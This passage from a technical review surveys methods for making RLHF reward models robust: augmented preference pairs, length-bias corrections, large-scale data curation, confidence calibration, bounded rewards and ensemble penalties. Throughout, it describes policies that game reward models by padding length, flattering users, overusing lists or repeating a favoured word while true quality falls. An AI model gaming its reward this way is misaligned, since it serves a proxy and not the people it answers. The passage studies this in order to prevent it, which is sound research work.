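Other papers also report that the added pairs are effective, including *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which describes a method for retraining a reward model on exploits discovered by search. But Liu and colleagues used the reward model only to judge responses from the original policy, so their experiments don't show how RRM performs when a policy keeps changing in response to its scores.

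The design also has two weaknesses. The added pairs reveal little about some spurious features that depend on the prompt, such as echoing the user's opinion, because the echo no longer flatters anyone when the answer appears under a different question. The design also treats some good qualities as artefacts because they don't depend on the prompt, such as clear grammar or courtesy.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents **Crome**, a method that targets individual qualities instead of whole responses. A language model lists the attributes that should determine quality for a given question, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. For example, it might replace a correct fact about blood pressure with a wrong one. The better version is labeled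 as preferred, and the reward model learns to respond to that attribute.

A clearer answer may also come out longer, so these pairs alone could still teach the reward model to favour length. Srivastava and colleagues therefore attach the same two answers to an unrelated question and label them a tie. Neither answer is any use there, and the difference in length should earn nothing. For a score gap of d, the loss on a tie is

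−½ log sigmoid(d) − ½ log sigmoid(−d),

which is lowest when d = 0. At a gap of 1, the reward model gives one answer a 73% chance of winning when it should give 50%, and training pushes the scores together with a force of 0.23. The ties proved important. Every version of Crome that included some kind of tie beat the version trained without them, whereas dropping the ties from RRM had made little difference to its policies.

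A pairwise reward model built on Gemma 2 9B scored 81.2% on RewardBench with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with Crome. Most of Crome's lead over RRM came from questions about safety and reasoning. With Qwen 2.5 7B as the base, the lead was only 1.1 points, and Crome did worse than RRM on difficult conversations.

Srivastava and colleagues also used reWordBench, which alters the test items without changing their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code. Crome was more accurate than the other models on 21 of 23 alterations. But its accuracy was still 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, almost as large a drop as RRM's 21.5%.

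The evidence on behaviour comes from a test in which each reward model picked the best of 32 finished responses. GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice to RRM's in 45% of cases, preferred RRM's in 22%, and called the rest ties. This is a mild form of optimisation because the language model that writes the responses is not trained on the scores.

Srivastava and colleagues support the method with a theorem that the number of spurious features hardly affects how well training recovers the true causes of quality. The theorem assumes that changing a real quality never changes a spurious feature. This excludes the case the ties are meant to handle, where changing clarity also changes length, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem. Crome also relies on a language model to define quality. If that model treats jargon as expertise, the new pairs will train the reward model to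 do the same.

### Correcting the scores or the architecture instead

A developer can also correct the scores instead of balancing the data. The correction by Huang and colleagues, described earlier, subtracts from each score the average for responses of similar length. Its refined form estimates that average with a local regression, which gives the most weight to the responses closest in length. Across 33 reward models, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Combining the correction with a fixed penalty per character raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.1 points on average, and the few reward models that got worse lost about one point at most.

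Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to choose pairs for direct preference optimization. Compared with training on the uncorrected scores, this raised length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 7 points for Gemma 2 9B. These gains are smaller than RRM's, but the two studies used different reward models and training settings, so the results don't show which method is better, though Huang and colleagues' method needs less compute.

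*ODIN* (2024) builds the separation into the reward model. An ordinary reward model ends in a single layer, or head, that turns its internal representation of a response into a score. ODIN has two heads, one for quality and one for length, and the sum of their scores has to predict the human preferences. A second loss,

|correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length),

pushes everything related to length out of the quality head and into the length head. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality score alone.

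Unlike the RRM and Crome studies, the ODIN study included reinforcement learning, using the algorithms PPO and ReMax. Policies trained on the quality score got better results at a given length than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, even after the researchers tuned length penalties and reward limits for the latter. A stronger KL penalty stopped responses from becoming excessively long, but it also kept the policy closer to its starting point and lowered its win score. The KL penalty discourages improvement as well as padding, which is a reason to correct the reward itself.

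Liu and colleagues trained their own version of ODIN to compare with RRM. The policy trained with it won 48.3% of length-adjusted comparisons, against 52.5% for RRM's policy and 33.5% for the ordinary reward model's. Correcting for length alone achieved nearly four fifths of RRM's gain over the ordinary model. But it leaves every other feature uncorrected, and optimisation can exploit those once length no longer raises the reward.

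**BiasReducer** extends the same approach to several features and doesn't retrain the reward model. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the final head, which computes a score as w · h plus a constant. Here h is the list of numbers that represents the response, and w is a list of weights. They first learn, for each named attribute, a direction C in which h tends to move as the attribute becomes stronger. The edited weights are

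w′ = w − λ × (w · C / C · C) × C.

Setting λ = 1 removes the effect of movement along C on the score, and a smaller λ removes only part of it. For each attribute, they choose the λ that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on a labelled validation set within a fixed limit. *HARVE* (2026) edits the head in a related way, using examples of hacked responses to find several directions to remove at once.

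Across five reward models, BiasReducer raised average accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three tests of bias. Fine-tuning the same models with RRM's procedure raised it by 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points. BiasReducer's largest gain was on cases where style conflicts with human preference, but average accuracy there rose only from 32.8% to 50.8%, about the same as guessing.

Liu, Miao and colleagues also trained two policies, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, by reinforcement learning, using Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. Qwen3 4B averaged 274 words per response before training, 331 after training on the original reward model and 285 after training on the edited one. Its quality rating was 4.24 out of 10 before training, 4.29 with the original reward model and 4.53 with the edited one. Llama 3.2 3B also became less wordy and less flattering with the edited reward model, but its quality was no higher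 than with the original. Both runs used the reward model that had gained most from editing on two of the three tests, so the usual benefit may be smaller.

This result, like most of the policy results above, relies on an AI judge, which is another reason for caution. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three language models as judges and found that the models chose the flattering response in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. An AI judge could therefore overrate a policy that learned to flatter.

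### When length is quality

Longer answers are sometimes really better. A proof needs its steps, for example, and a request for a detailed plan calls for detail. This objection, raised earlier to Huang and colleagues' correction, applies to any method that removes all correlation between score and length.

Suppose half of the prompts ask for an explanation, where the longer of two answers deserves an extra point, and half ask for a single fact, where it deserves nothing extra. The reward model gives the longer answer an extra point in both cases. Huang and colleagues' correction estimates a one-point bonus for length by averaging over all the prompts, then subtracts it everywhere. This fixes the scores for facts but takes away the point that longer explanations deserve. ODIN has the same problem because its loss also handles length across all kinds of prompt together.

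Huang and colleagues show that their correction adapts to the reward model, reversing few preferences when scores depend only weakly on length. Developers can also adjust its strength. But it makes the same correction whether a reward model scores longer responses higher because they are better or because they are padded.

RRM and Crome have an advantage here in principle, because they keep the original pairs. A reward model can still learn from these that length helps when a question needs an explanation but not when it asks for a fact. The added ties only train it to give no credit for length when an answer responds to a different question. Benchmark averages don't show how well reward models learn this distinction in practice.

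For each new set of responses, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with each one and by how much the corresponding edit would change the scores, then applies the highest-ranked edits. With a single edit, choosing it separately for each dataset raised accuracy by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points on the three tests, compared with 6.6, 10.1 and 1.0 points when always using the edit that had looked best on the validation data. About 100 responses from each part of a dataset were usually enough to make the same choice as the full set.

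This answers part of the objection, since a dataset on which scores hardly depend on length will probably keep its length bonus. But every prompt within a dataset gets the same edit. The ranking also uses no human preferences from the new dataset, so an attribute could be suppressed even if people there would approve of it. The limit on lost accuracy offers some protection, but only for prompts like those in the validation set. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results show how such a ranking could mislead. Of the five features they studied, the reward models favoured lists most strongly, and their preferences also matched people's most closely on lists.

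## Does curating the data make the reward model generalise better?

The methods in the last section correct a reward model for particular features of a response. Curation is broader, because the developer checks whether the labels are right and whether the pairs cover the situations the reward model will have to judge. On most published tests, careful curation helps a great deal, and far more than adding uncurated data. The gain is much smaller on at least one test of preferences that ordinary benchmarks leave out.

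The main example is Skywork AI's *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million, and used them to train reward models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. They trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so any improvement must come mostly from the data and the underlying language models.

### How the pipeline chooses pairs

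The first stage uses both people and language models, and starts from Skywork's earlier collection of 80,000 pairs. For each pair, a language model writes a note giving the type of task, how objective and how controversial the preference is, what a good answer should have, and how to judge this pair. Annotators then choose the better response. They may consult search engines and language models, and must search to check factual claims, but they make the final judgement themselves. Labels made this way are called gold, and labels made by language models are called silver. The reward model is trained on the silver labels and tested on the gold ones.

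Eight rounds follow, each drawing new pairs from the areas where the current reward model does badly. Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the correct label of a gold pair. The number of similar pairs to fetch from the unverified pool is

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5.

At p = 0.7, this gives 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, so the pipeline fetches 3 pairs. At 0.95 it fetches 1, and at 0.5 or below it fetches 8. For example, if the reward model misjudges a comparison between two database queries, the next round adds up to eight similar comparisons. The rule can only find weaknesses that some gold pair exposes, so the variety of the gold pairs limits what it can repair.

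Several language models then label each new pair, with similar gold pairs and their human labels included in the prompt as examples. Each model labels each pair more than once, and the labels are pooled. The first stage produced about a million pairs.

The second stage handles the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human work, using consistency filtering, which compares each pair's existing label with the predictions of trained models. One rule keeps a pair if the best reward model from the first stage gives its label a probability above 0.5, and sends the rest to the language models. A stricter rule uses a second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs. The label must agree with that model and with either the first reward model or the language models.

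### What the curated data gained

The 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2 over seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for an earlier reward model with 70 billion parameters. The larger model scored higher on RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Comparing reward models built on the same base model is a fairer test of the data, and both reward models below use Llama 3.1 8B.

| Benchmark | Earlier Skywork data (80,000 pairs) | New curated data (26 million pairs) |
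|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.1 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 71.8 | 84.1 |
| PPE Preference (votes from Chatbot Arena) | 62.2 | 77.3 |
| PPE Correctness (answers that can be checked) | 62.5 | 83.4 |
| RMB (49 kinds of everyday task) | 66.6 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench (small errors and misleading style) | 64.7 | 92.8 |
| JudgeBench (hard factual and reasoning questions) | 62.9 | 80.0 |
| Average | 69.1 | 85.8 |

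The average rose by 16.7 points. By comparison, the 70-billion-parameter model, which has almost nine times as many parameters, averaged only 4.7 points more than the earlier Skywork model. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that the two models' training data are related, but the comparison is rough because the larger model's developers also changed the loss. The new data produced a similar gain with a second base model. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a reward model trained from Gemma 2 9B on the earlier Skywork data scored 66.9 on RM-Bench, while Liu, Zeng and colleagues reached 86.1 with the same base and their own data. The base model still matters, though. With the same 26 million pairs, Qwen3 8B averaged 79.3, 6.5 points below Llama 3.1 8B.

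In the hard part of RM-Bench, the worse answer has the more attractive style. Accuracy on this part rose from 49.3% to 86.5%, even though the pipeline did not target any particular stylistic feature. Broad curation can evidently reduce a bias that nobody identified beforehand.

With this much data, the reward model could have memorised test questions. Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt, and a stricter check afterwards found no real overlap. The 12-point gain on *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2026) is also reassuring because that benchmark uses new prompts written by people, while most benchmarks reuse old ones.

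The original RewardBench is a poor guide to how well a reward model generalises. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring over 90 on RewardBench did not reliably do better on other benchmarks than those scoring about 80. A reward model built on Gemma 2 27B scored 94.4 on RewardBench but averaged 60.1 on the other six benchmarks, while an older one built on Mistral 7B scored 80.9 and averaged 62.2. RRM and Crome made their RewardBench gains in this range, so their results on policies and on reworded test items are better evidence for them than those gains.

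A reward model can do well on RewardBench for the wrong reasons. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) points out that in RewardBench's mathematics questions the correct answer often appears in a box and the wrong one after a heading, which favours reward models trained on data from GPT-4. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained a small reward model on the 80,000 Skywork pairs, and it scored 75.9% on RewardBench. When they cut every training response to its first 40%, the result was 76.4%. The difference is too small to mean much, but removing more than half of each response did not lower the score, even though the shortened responses gave the model no examples of errors that come later, such as a mistake in the last line of a proof.

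Most of what curation gained on the usual benchmarks didn't carry over to a test where the right answer depends on who is asking. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four answers to each question in different styles, then a new prompt to suit each answer. For a question about armed robbery, a terse and formal answer fits a request for the legal definition, while a long and casual one fits a talk for teenagers. The earlier Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B ranked 64.7% of pairs correctly and its successor ranked 68.0%, a gain of about 3 points, compared with roughly 16 on the seven usual benchmarks. The successor built on Qwen3 8B ranked 70.0% correctly, although it usually does worse than the Llama one. None of the 24 reward models in the study picked the right answer out of four more than 49.3% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. People checked only a fifth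 of the test, so some of the "right" answers may be debatable.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also used the reward models for reinforcement learning and tested the resulting policies on four benchmarks of chat ability. A policy based on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 33.2 before this training. Training against the earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork model lowered it to 31.6, and training against the new one raised it to 40.9. A policy based on Qwen2.5 7B went from 40.0 to 45.9 with the earlier reward model and to 52.3 with the new one. The more accurate reward model produced the better policy in both cases, although higher accuracy does not guarantee this.

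Newer systems have overtaken these reward models on some tests. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports 90.7 on RewardBench 2 and 91.6 on JudgeBench, against 84.1 and 80.0 for the Llama-based model, though the two are almost level on RM-Bench. The newer system uses a language model rather than a trained scorer. The language model compares two responses, writes criteria for the differences it finds and then judges by them. *One Bias After Another* (2026), published a month later in March 2026, still described the Llama-based model as the leader on RewardBench 2.

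Trained scorers are still competitive. In *Skill-RM* (2026), the Llama-based Skywork model averages 85.6 on three benchmarks, above the 83.8 of a rubric system that uses a language model four times as large. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) also finds that Skywork has the best average, but its own rubric method scores 17.8 points higher on judging whether a response follows precise instructions. Skywork leads by 24 points on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, which the paper attributes to a dedicated set of safety preferences in its training data. Here too, the scorer is strongest where its training data covers the relevant kind of comparison.

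### Quantity, filtering and human labels

More data did little by itself to improve the reward model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained one reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets and another on all of them together. The best single dataset gave an average score of 69.4, and the combination gave 68.9. The model trained on 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena scored highest on PPE Preference, which also comes from Chatbot Arena, but averaged only 61.7 overall, because it had learned the preferences of Chatbot Arena's voters and little about correctness or safety.

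An earlier version of the pipeline, with 16 million pairs, shows which parts of the curation mattered. The scores are averages over several benchmarks.

| Training data | Seed stage | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No curation | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model, no human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels flipped | 70.5 | 74.5 |
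| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels flipped | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage did not improve on the seed model. The results with flipped labels are the most informative, because if a filter rejects a pair for having a wrong label, reversing that label should produce a useful example. Flipped pairs added 4.0 points after eight rounds with human guidance but 0.3 without it, which suggests that the automatic filter often misidentified which labels were wrong. An experimental version of the final model, also trained on flipped pairs from the discarded 14 million, averaged 88.6 instead of 85.8, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues warn that they lacked the resources to check that pool properly.

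About 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to outperform the earlier 70-billion-parameter one. This is good evidence that quality matters more than quantity, but 290,000 pairs selected without the months of human work that went into this pipeline may not give the same result. Scores kept rising as more curated pairs were added, so the rest of the data was useful too.

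Fewer than 20 human annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, at $0.10 to $0.70 a pair. At that pace they would have produced around 100,000 labels, well under 1% of the 26 million in the final dataset.

The reward model improved much more when annotators had more information and tools. In a single-round experiment, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised its average score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when annotators also saw a language model's notes on each pair, and 74.2 when they followed the full procedure, which included search and other tools. The three groups of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points for unrelated reasons, so the unaided human labels may not have helped at all. In another single-round test, labels from language models alone added 0.1 points, and showing the models similar gold examples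 added a further 0.9.

A comparison of labelling methods supports the same conclusion. Language models alone agreed with the gold labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones, people without tools on 81% and 76%, and language models guided by human examples on 93% and 84%. The guided models' scores are somewhat inflated, because the gold labels came from the same guidelines and the models had seen examples of them. Still, people who can't run programs or look up facts are plausibly noisy judges of code and history.

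Program checks can also produce noisy labels. *CodeScaler* (2026) builds its pairs by ranking a program that passes every test above one that fails any. If the tests leave out an unusual input, a faulty program can pass, and the reward model learns to prefer it or not to penalise its fault. *CodeScaler* addresses this by starting from 24,000 problems with verified tests.

### When a reward model selects its own data

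When consistency filtering uses a reward model to select reliable labels, that model's errors can carry over to the next reward model trained on those labels, even though the data may look cleaner.

In a hypothetical dataset of 2,000 pairs, the longer response is better in half the pairs and the shorter one in the other half. In each half, 80% of the labels are correct, so the dataset is balanced, with 1,000 labels favouring longer responses and 1,000 favouring shorter ones. A reward model that overrates length then filters the dataset. It judges 90% of pairs correctly when the longer response is better but only 50% when the shorter one is, and its mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the labels.

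| | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better | 720 | 20 |
| Shorter response is better | 400 | 100 |

The filter raised the share of correct labels from 80% to 90%. But it also turned a dataset that was balanced for length into one where the longer response is chosen in 820 of the 1,240 remaining pairs, or 66%. This is about the same as the imbalance for lists in the earlier Skywork data. A new reward model trained on these pairs would learn to favour length, and would apply that bias when filtering the next batch.

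RRM's filter, described in the last section, does the opposite and keeps the pairs that a reward model predicts badly. It can do this because the labels on its added pairs are correct by construction in most cases, so when the reward model disagrees with a label, the reward model is usually wrong. When label quality is unknown, either the label or the reward model may be wrong. Discarding every pair on which they disagree therefore removes many labelling errors, but also some of the examples the reward model could have learned most from.

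Some recipes leave this risk in place. The recipe in *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) for selecting direct preference optimization data admits a pair only if a reward model already scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tried to limit the risk with their second reward model, and asked people to judge samples of the pairs the filters had kept and flipped.

| Reward model used as the filter | People agree with kept labels | People agree with flipped labels |
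|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Earlier Skywork model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
| Both earlier models together | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
| Model trained on human-verified pairs | 84% | 88% |
| The last two together | 86% | 92% |

Combining the two earlier models was no better than using the larger one alone. They learned from nearly the same data, so they probably share many mistakes, and their agreement is weak evidence that a label is right. The model trained on human-verified pairs was much more useful. In about one case in seven, even the best combination kept a label that people disputed.

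These figures are evidence against the charge that the filter merely enforces the reward model's preferences, but they don't rule it out. An average of 86% could hide a much lower figure for short answers, as in the example. The two models in the final filter are not fully independent either, because human-verified examples also guided the silver labels that trained the first one. If the annotation guidelines undervalue brevity, both models will learn the same bias and agree with each other.

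### Disagreement that isn't noise

Some preference pairs have no single correct label, so cleaning the labels cannot resolve every disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced most disagreements between annotators to causes such as a vague request or a matter of style. For example, someone who asks for "a summary of the French Revolution" might want a paragraph or three pages, so two annotators can reasonably choose differently. The paper also found that standard Bradley-Terry reward models do not account for such disagreement.

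Liu, Zeng and colleagues mostly avoided such pairs. Their annotators prioritised objective and uncontroversial comparisons and discarded a pair when they couldn't tell which response was better. The language models classified about three quarters of the pairs as objective and only 6% as highly controversial. The team chose this approach because, in early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on spurious features such as text format. They give no figures for this, but it makes sense, because when the content of two responses doesn't predict the label, a reward model can only learn from any small regularities in their format.

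Curation leaves people with unusual preferences under-represented in the data, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. This may also help to explain the small gains on RMGAP, where the better response depends on what a particular user wants. Adding that context to the prompt would resolve some disagreements. For example, the two annotators would disagree much less if the request included "in one paragraph".

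Filtering for agreement can also distort the scores. Suppose a dataset contains 100 comparisons between roughly the same two kinds of response, A and B, and 73 of the labels favour A. Bradley-Terry training on all 100 scores A about 1 point above B, which matches the 73–27 split. Filtering the data for agreement with a reward model that scores A higher will drop or flip the 27 labels for B. Every remaining label then favours A, so these pairs no longer limit how large the gap can grow. The ranking of the two responses and the model's accuracy stay the same, but a policy trained on the new scores is pushed much harder towards A.

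## Does calibrating the reward model's confidence restrain the agent?

Calibrating the reward model's confidence restrains the agent somewhat, but it doesn't correct the model's preferences. If the filtering just described leads a reward model to predict that 95% of people will prefer response A when only 73% do, the model is overconfident and the gap between its scores is too large. Shrinking the gap reduces how strongly training pushes the policy toward A. But the usual correction doesn't change the order of the responses, so a response wrongly ranked first stays first. Changing the order requires an estimate of where the reward model is likely to be wrong, and current estimates miss errors that are common to all the training data.

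### Measuring the error

The standard measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort test pairs into bins by predicted probability and compare the average prediction in each bin with how often people agreed. They then average the differences, weighting each bin by its number of pairs. Suppose a reward model makes these predictions about 1,000 pairs:

| Pairs in bin | Predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scored response | How often they do | Difference |
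|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 300 | 73% | 62% | 11 points |
| 200 | 95% | 81% | 14 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 11 + 0.2 × 14 = 8.6 points.

The table uses the prediction for the higher-scored response. Using the prediction for the response people chose would be a mistake, as *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) explains. The chosen response wins every pair by definition, so only a reward model that was always certain and always right could reach zero error. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, avoids this problem by counting every pair twice, once in each direction. Counting pairs that way gives the same 8.6 points here.

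Published errors vary widely. *RewardUQ* found errors below 10 points on RewardBench for reward models built on two small language models. On the same benchmark, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports 26.7 points for a baseline and 5.2 for its own best model. It groups scores into three tiers first, so its figures aren't comparable with the others.

A low calibration error doesn't make a reward model useful. A model that gives every response the same score predicts a 50% chance that either response in a pair is preferred. That prediction is perfectly calibrated if each pair is counted in both orders, but a policy can learn nothing from it. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* found that adding wrong labels to the training data lowered the calibration error, probably because noisy labels make a reward model less certain.

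### Dividing the scores by a temperature

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. It divides every score gap by a number T, so the predicted probability becomes sigmoid(gap / T). Developers choose the T that makes the predictions best match people's choices on pairs held back from training. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fits each temperature on 11,026 pairs and measures the result on 11,535 pairs with different prompts. In the table above, T = 2 changes the predictions from 60%, 73% and 95% to 55%, 62% and 81%, which removes the error. With real data, a single T rarely fits every bin this well.

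The best policy depends only on the ratio of the scores to β, so training on scores divided by T is equivalent to multiplying β by T. The policy moves in the same direction from the reference policy, but not as far. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) likewise notes that temperature scaling preserves the ranking and changes only how sharp the probabilities are.

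In the earlier example, a bonus of 0.64 for lists multiplied the odds of writing one by about 608 at β = 0.1. With T = 2, the bonus falls to 0.32 and the multiplier to about 25. A policy that initially wrote lists half the time would write them 96% of the time instead of 99.8%.

In that example, though, calibration would set T to 1, not 2. The reward model predicted that people would choose the list 65.5% of the time, and they did, so it was already perfectly calibrated and the multiplier stays at 608. The weak KL penalty turned a modest preference into near-certainty, and calibrating the reward model's confidence would not prevent that.

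Calibration can also make a policy optimise harder. An underconfident reward model, like the one Anthropic trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, needs a T below 1. At T = 0.5, the multiplier for lists would rise from 608 to about 370,000. T has no effect if a system generates 16 answers and picks the one with the highest score, because dividing all the scores by 2 doesn't change which is highest. Some training methods divide rewards by their standard deviation, which also cancels T.

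*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a more flexible method, isotonic regression, which fits a rising step-shaped curve from scores to observed win rates. According to the paper, the right curve depends on the prompt, since the same score can mean different things for code and for a poem. A single curve for all prompts can therefore leave errors that cancel on average, like those in the rain example.

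### Bounding the reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compress high scores more than low ones. Their method, Preference As Reward, compares each new response with one or more reference responses to the same prompt. The policy then trains on

average over the references of sigmoid(r − r_ref),

where r is the new response's score and r_ref a reference response's. With one reference, this is the reward model's predicted probability that people would prefer the new response. The reward is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.73 when the new response is one point ahead, 0.95 at three points and 0.998 at six. It can never exceed 1.

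Suppose a good response scores three points above the reference and an exploit scores six. If the reference policy produces them equally often and β is 0.1, the best policy for the raw scores produces the exploit about 10 trillion times as often as the good response. With Preference As Reward, it produces the exploit only 1.6 times as often. The method works like a temperature that rises with the score, from about 4 near the reference to about 22 at three points above it.

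Fu and colleagues chose this shape because they had found that reward hacking tends to begin once the reward passes a certain level, while low rewards are safer to optimise. Large rewards also destabilise PPO, because the critic, a second network that predicts the rewards, learns poorly when they vary too much.

The experiments used PPO to train Gemma 2 2B, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning. With the ordinary reward, the reward score kept rising while the win rate fell. The same happened with ODIN, the two-headed reward model described earlier, and with clipping the rewards or dividing them by their standard deviation. Preference As Reward ended with the highest win rate, and on AlpacaEval 2 it beat the other methods by at least 5 points. It needed only one reference response per prompt and kept working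 over two full passes through the data.

These results also depend on an AI judge and one small policy. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is unavoidable if training goes on long enough. Their method gives developers more time to stop training. It can't do more by itself, because the sigmoid always rises with the score, so an exploit that scored highest before still scores highest.

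Confidence calibration matters more for this reward than for a raw score. If the reward model is overconfident, the reward curve flattens too soon, and the policy gains little from further real improvements. With T = 2, a three-point lead earns 0.82 instead of 0.95, which leaves more room to reward a better answer. Changing β would not have the same effect here, because T changes the shape of the curve.

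### Disagreement and missing data

A reward model might predict 50% for two different reasons. Perhaps 1,000 people compared two poems and split evenly, in which case collecting more labels wouldn't help. Statisticians call this kind of doubt aleatoric. Or perhaps the training data contain no poems of that kind, so the prediction is little more than a guess. This doubt is called epistemic, and more labels would help reduce it.

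A single score can't express this difference. *RewardUQ* therefore studies reward models that give each response a score and a margin, such as 2.0 ± 1.5. Bradley-Terry probabilities already account for disagreement between people, so the margin only has to reflect the lack of data. If the ranges for two responses overlap, the reward model isn't confident about which is better.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward when it is uncertain, whether because data are missing or because people's tastes differ. The case for this is clear for missing data but weaker for differing tastes, because the discount could steer a policy away from any answer that some people love and others dislike.

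Missing data also explain how a reward model can pass a calibration test and then be confidently wrong. Suppose one in 1,000 test pairs compares a story that contains a certain word with one that doesn't. The reward model predicts that 95% of people will prefer the story with the word, but people are evenly split. This 45-point error adds only 0.045 points to the expected calibration error and hardly affects the choice of T. If the policy then learns to put the word in almost every story, as Baldo and colleagues' policy did with "galactic", the error applies to almost every comparison between a new story and an old one.

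For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* warns that a calibration fitted to earlier versions of a policy stops being valid as the policy improves. Refitting it would require people to label the new behaviour.

### Penalising uncertain rewards

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. Models trained from different random starting points should agree where the data determine the score and may disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement gives an estimate of the second kind of doubt.

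Coste and colleagues (2024) introduced three ways to combine scores from several reward models. One takes the mean, another takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) analyses these methods mathematically. Suppose eight of ten reward models give response A a score of 3 and the other two give it −1, while all ten give response B a score of 2. A has the higher mean, 2.2 against 2, but B ranks higher by lowest score, and also by the third method unless the multiple is very small.

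| Rule | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Lowest score | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.8 | 2.0 |

A scores higher under the mean, but B scores higher under the other two rules. So, unlike a temperature, a penalty for disagreement can change which response the policy learns to give.

Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules approximate one formula. They imagine an adversary who shifts belief towards the lower scores but pays a cost, weighted by β, for moving away from the ensemble's actual distribution. The resulting reward is

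−β × log(average of exp(−r / β)).

This approaches the mean score as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks towards zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus a penalty, which is the variance divided by 2β. The usual KL weight can set the size of the penalty, so developers have one less number to tune.

The normal approximation can be very inaccurate when β is small. At β = 0.1, it gives response A a score of about −12, although none of the ten models scored it below −1. The exact formula gives −0.84. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, and they report no experiments testing this choice.

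A policy's caution comes from the decision to guard against the worst case, not from the measure of uncertainty alone. Without an adversary, a standard Bayesian treatment reverses both minus signs in the formula, which raises response A's reward at β = 0.1 to 2.98, well above the mean.

According to Hahami and colleagues, Coste and colleagues found that the two pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions in 2024, both for reinforcement learning and for picking the best of several responses, but found that members of an ensemble can share failures. Taking the lowest score could do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

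Shared errors are a serious limitation because the members usually learn from the same data. If ten reward models learn from pairs in which people chose the list 65.5% of the time, they may all add about 0.64 for a list. Because they agree, there is no penalty, and the policy learns to write lists just as it would from one reward model. The two earlier Skywork models used as filters in the last section probably had the same weakness.

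Disagreement between reward models' scores can also be meaningless, since one model might score every response five points higher than another while predicting the same preferences. *RewardUQ* adds a term to the training loss that keeps scores near zero, so that such shifts don't look like uncertainty.

*RewardUQ* compared two kinds of ensemble with two other methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, and none was consistently best. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that leave the language model fixed and train only a small addition did much better when they started from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model than from a general one. The study trained no policies, so it doesn't show which uncertainty estimates best prevent reward hacking.

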